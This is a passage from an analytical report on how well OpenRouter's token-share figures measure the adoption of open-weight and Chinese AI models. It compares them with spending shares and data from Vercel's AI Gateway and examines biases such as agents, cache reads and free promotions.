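OpenRouter's figures are more prominent in press coverage of American policy than in official policy documents. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes an inquiry into US companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April and to DoorDash in July. The chairmen want to know where the models came from, whether their makers copied American systems and how companies deploy them. The announcement cites no OpenRouter figures, and token counts would not provide this information.

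The chairmen also want stronger American open-weight models, much as Lambert does. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) makes the related argument that low prices and open weights bring Chinese models more users, whose work on the models improves them and attracts still more users. As evidence of adoption, the paper's key findings cite the more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had derived from Qwen. The News International's article on the paper, *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, added OpenRouter, saying that Chinese models dominate "worldwide usage rankings" on both platforms.

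eWeek followed its report of the 60% share with a warning from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the administration could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology. Bessent had made the remark earlier, and the words that eWeek quotes concern theft, not market share.

### The interests of those who publish the figures

OpenRouter makes money when developers buy access to models through it. Nagle and Yue put its fee at 5.5% of the credits customers bought in November 2025. Rankings that show developers switching between models advertise OpenRouter's service, which makes switching easy.

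OpenRouter's investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Menlo Ventures and Sequoia Capital, which took part in a $40 million funding round announced in June 2025. *State of AI*, the most detailed study of OpenRouter's traffic, was written by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz. The market size that Nagle and Yue preferred was based on a Menlo survey. Using it made their result more cautious, because the two alternative estimates were higher, at $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

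Several of the researchers have ties to open software or open models. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo open models, and published an essay called *Farewell Ai2* in June 2026. OpenRouter and Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand private data for their report.

These interests are more likely to affect which figures people publicise than to make the counts wrong, because OpenRouter charges customers by the token and needs accurate counts to bill them. A company that sells access to many models has good reason to promote a chart of tokens, which makes cheap models look large, and a Chinese newspaper has good reason to repeat it. Yicai Global, which is also Chinese, reported the 30-week lead but warned that the figures are not global market shares and that Chinese developers have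 had trouble turning the traffic into revenue.

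## How well token share measures adoption

OpenRouter's token counts probably measure use on its own platform accurately. How well they reflect adoption elsewhere depends on how much AI model use goes through OpenRouter and how much the rest differs from it.

### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter had just under 1% of the inference market in 2025, but their other figures imply about 0.5% in dollar terms. They equate savings of $104 million to $146 million with 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue, which implies revenue of about $182 million for the year, and their preferred estimate of the whole market is $35.1 billion.

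$182 million ÷ $35.1 billion = 0.5%

The result is 0.4% using the market size derived from Google's disclosed token volumes, and 0.3% using the one derived from OpenAI's API revenue.

OpenRouter's share of the market was larger when measured in tokens. When Aubakirova and colleagues released their study in December 2025, OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day, about 12% of the roughly 8.6 trillion a day that OpenAI's API had averaged in October. Its share of all API traffic must have been well below 12%, since Google, Anthropic and others also sell access directly.

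By late November 2026, OpenRouter's traffic had reached 30 trillion tokens a day. Lambert reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for businesses, was serving more than 40 trillion a day that month through customers' customised models alone.

30 trillion ÷ 40 trillion = 75%

One part of Fireworks' business handled more tokens than all of OpenRouter. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day. If it were 100 trillion, OpenRouter would have 23% of the two companies' combined traffic, and a smaller share once OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other providers were included.

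OpenRouter's customers are self-selected, so its token shares may not represent AI use worldwide. If the platform handled 5% of the world's tokens and 72% of those went to open-weight models, those open-weight tokens would make up 3.6% of the world's total. The worldwide open-weight share could then be anywhere from 3.6% to 98.6%, depending on the traffic outside OpenRouter.

### Which way the missing traffic pushes the result

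| Traffic outside OpenRouter | What it mostly hides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Closed models | ChatGPT and Gemini run on their owners' closed models |
| First-party APIs | Closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly to large customers, though DeepSeek and Moonshot sell directly too |
| Cloud contracts | Probably closed models | Amazon and Microsoft sell both kinds |
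| Specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together | Open-weight models | Their main business is running open-weight models |
| Self-hosting | Open-weight models | Customers cannot download a closed model |

Consumer apps are a large gap in what OpenRouter token shares cover. Nagle and Yue leave out subscription chatbots, which they describe as a significant part of the AI economy. Use through cloud contracts is harder to judge without a breakdown by type of model, which Lambert has not seen from Amazon or Microsoft.

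Because OpenRouter doesn't record self-hosted use, its token shares undercount small models in particular. Small models account for most Hugging Face downloads, and many can run on a laptop. Laptop use could involve many people but relatively few tokens, since a laptop processes text more slowly than a data centre.

OpenRouter's customers also differ from other businesses. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter as the choice of developers who want the cheapest useful model from a wide selection. Vercel, which hosts web applications, has its own router, AI Gateway, which attracts teams already on its platform. Kong sells routing software to large companies that want to keep control of it inside their own systems. Open-weight models are usually cheaper, so they will tend to have a larger share of use on a platform that attracts developers looking for low prices.

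OpenRouter probably overstates the open-weight share of all AI use, mainly because it misses the consumer apps and direct sales of the big closed labs. This is less certain than it would have seemed in 2025, because the Fireworks figure shows that OpenRouter also misses a very large volume of open-weight use.

### From tokens to money

A group's spend share depends on its token share and on relative prices. Let *s* be the open-weight token share, and suppose that a closed token costs *r* times as much as an open-weight one on average. If an open-weight token costs one unit, customers spend *s* on open-weight models for every (1 − *s*)*r* they spend on closed ones. So:

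open-weight spend share = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives both shares for AI Gateway in July 2026. Open-weight models had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, which makes *r* about 6:

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.64 × 6) = 0.36 ÷ 4.2 = 8.6%

The price gap between closed and open-weight tokens varies from month to month. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 29% of tokens and just under 4% of spending in June, so closed tokens cost about ten times as much. The gap narrowed in July because customers took up Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two open-weight models that cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14%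 of estimated spending in August.

The brokerage CLSA has made a similar estimate for OpenRouter. It gives Chinese models 65% of tokens and 30% of spending in September 2026.

| Month (2026) | Router | Models | Token share | Spend share | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | AI Gateway | Open-weight | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | AI Gateway | Open-weight | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
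| August | AI Gateway | Open-weight | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| September | OpenRouter | Chinese | 65% | 30% | 4.3 |

CLSA's price ratio compares Chinese models with all others, including cheap or free open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which lower the ratio. The higher token share explains only part of the difference from Vercel's August figures. At Vercel's price ratio, 65% of tokens would account for 19% of spending, compared with CLSA's 30%. Customers who pay for the most expensive closed models may be more likely to use AI Gateway or buy directly from the labs than to use OpenRouter.

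If open-weight models had 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, they would have had between 20% and 37% of spending at the ratios in the table. Their share of spending would reach half only if closed tokens cost about 2.5 times as much as open-weight ones.

Vercel's spending figures are also estimates, because it values every request at the lab's list price and ignores negotiated discounts. Its open-weight category covers only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. This excludes Qwen and gpt-oss, as well as Kimi K3 when another company runs it, so the true open-weight shares are higher. Databricks, which publishes an index based on thousands of businesses, uses a wider definition that includes Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. It also prices cache reads at their own lower rate, which matters a lot for agents.

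Anthropic, a closed lab, received 65% of July's spending on AI Gateway but handled only 30% of the tokens. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

### Why neither measure captures value

Token counts are a poor guide to the value of work because the same result can take very different numbers of tokens. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before fixing a bug adds ten times as much to the count as one that fixes it in 2,000.

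Spending has the opposite problem, since it falls when work gets cheaper. Suppose a company moves a $600-a-month job from a closed model to an open-weight one that costs a sixth as much. Its monthly spending on closed models falls by $600, and its spending on open-weight models rises by $100. Neither share shows the $500 saving, which is the main benefit of the switch.

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. If a closed lab halves its prices to stop customers leaving, those customers benefit from open-weight competition while all their tokens and money still go to the closed lab.

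Vercel defends spending as a measure on the grounds that people pay more where a mistake would be costly. Its own data doesn't fit this well. In April, back-office agents, which do administrative work, accounted for 15% of tokens and 6% of costs (Vercel, 2026). In June, they accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Mistakes in administrative work can hardly have become so much more costly in two months. A change in which customers used the agents, or which models the agents ran on, is a more likely explanation.

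### What can move token share without wider adoption

Free offers can raise a model's token count quickly. During its free promotions in February, MiniMax M2.5 gained about 1.6 trillion tokens in a week, roughly 13% of OpenRouter's traffic at the time. The promotions explain only part of that rise. The same increase would be less than 1% of the traffic in November. In September, the free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra had under 3% of the week's tokens. Promotions of this size can change the rankings, but they cannot explain an open-weight share above 70%.

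Agents complicate the use of token share as a measure of adoption even more. Vercel (2026) found that just under a quarter of requests in May ended in a tool call, in which the model uses another program, but these requests accounted for well over half of all tokens. Vercel also reported that Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. A developer who replaces a chatbot with an agent can therefore multiply a model's token count without adding any users.

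Counting cache reads raises the open-weight share only if open-weight models do more of the repetitive work than closed ones. Coding agents that run on Anthropic's models also resend their history. If cache reads made up 90% of open-weight tokens and 80% of closed ones, leaving them out would cut an open-weight share of 72% to 56%. If both figures were 90%, the share would stay at 72%. OpenRouter's 90% figure is for one DeepSeek model, so it isn't enough to make the correction.

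That model's successor, V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November. If its users had all moved to a closed model, the open-weight share would have dropped from about 72% to about 41%. The share therefore depends heavily on a few products. An app with many users can cause a smaller drop by switching its default to a closed model, even if none of its users notice.

Open-weight adoption looks lower when measured by customers instead of tokens. In June, when open-weight models had 29% of AI Gateway's tokens, Vercel found that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers used an open-weight model in production. The customer figure uses the broader definition of open-weight, which includes Qwen and gpt-oss, so the gap would be wider if both figures used the same definition. But token use can also lag behind adoption. In the two weeks after GLM 5.2's launch, its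 number of customers grew far faster than its token use.

Spending on closed models is also concentrated. Fortune (2026) reports that, in Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. A closed lab's large share of spending may therefore reflect a few very heavy users.

### What the tokens are used for

In 2025, roleplay accounted for about half of the open-weight tokens in the data that Aubakirova and colleagues analysed. This broad category combined role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue. The task labels began only in May 2025, and the researchers excluded prompts that the software could not classify with enough confidence and omitted the "other" category from most of their analyses. The share is therefore approximate, but much of the open-weight use in 2025 was clearly entertainment, and such use is weak evidence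 about what businesses were adopting.

Coding and other agent work seem to have replaced roleplay as the main use. Programming accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of 2025, although that figure includes closed models. Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*, a summary of Vercel's first report, puts agent work at 59% of AI Gateway's tokens in spring 2026, about twice its share six months earlier. Personal assistants were the largest category in April, with 40% of tokens compared with 20% for coding agents, but coding was the largest by July. DeepSeek gained in both categories, and its share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled in a month.

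AI Gateway's customers are mostly teams building applications, so roleplay may never have been common there. A lower roleplay share on OpenRouter also does not mean that people do less roleplay, because other uses may have grown faster. Open-weight models handled about 1.9 trillion tokens a week in November 2025. If half of those were roleplay and weekly roleplay tokens have since grown fivefold, roleplay would now be only about 3% of open-weight tokens.

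### OpenRouter as an early indicator

OpenRouter's data may be more useful for forecasting because its customers are unusual. They can change models by editing a line of code, while a bank with an annual contract may need months to approve a new supplier. If both eventually want the same models, the change will appear first in OpenRouter's data.

Router customers switch models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's router have a half-life of six weeks. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, Vercel found that three in five had changed at least a quarter of their mix of models.

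The later rise on AI Gateway fits the idea well. At the start of June, open-weight models had about 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify. Their share on AI Gateway was 28.4% on 24 June and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In mid-October heise online (2026), a German technology news site, reported that their share there had passed 70% for the first time. AI Gateway reached OpenRouter's June level about four months later.

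The real delay was probably shorter, because Vercel's narrow definition of open-weight lowers its figures. AI Gateway's customers may also have been responding to the same new models as OpenRouter's customers, rather than following their lead. DeepSeek's share of AI Gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July. OpenRouter's figures can also mislead, and a forecast based on those from the summer of 2025 would have proved wrong by December.

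AI Gateway is also a router, so its customers can switch just as easily. A better test is whether ordinary corporate buyers follow. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, found in its late-2025 survey that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. That left at most about 12% for everyone else, including nearly all open-weight models. The survey came before the 2026 rise, so it can provide a baseline for the forecast but can't test it.

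Ramp's figures are more recent and cover businesses' spending beyond the routers. Fortune reports that the share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable available, fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. The price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price on AI Gateway fell 23.2% in August.

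These figures suggest that corporate buyers are moving to cheaper models, as OpenRouter's customers did earlier. They don't show that the cheaper models are open-weight. On AI Gateway, 85% of the tokens OpenAI added in July went to GPT-5-Nano, a closed model that costs about a sixth of the router's average price.
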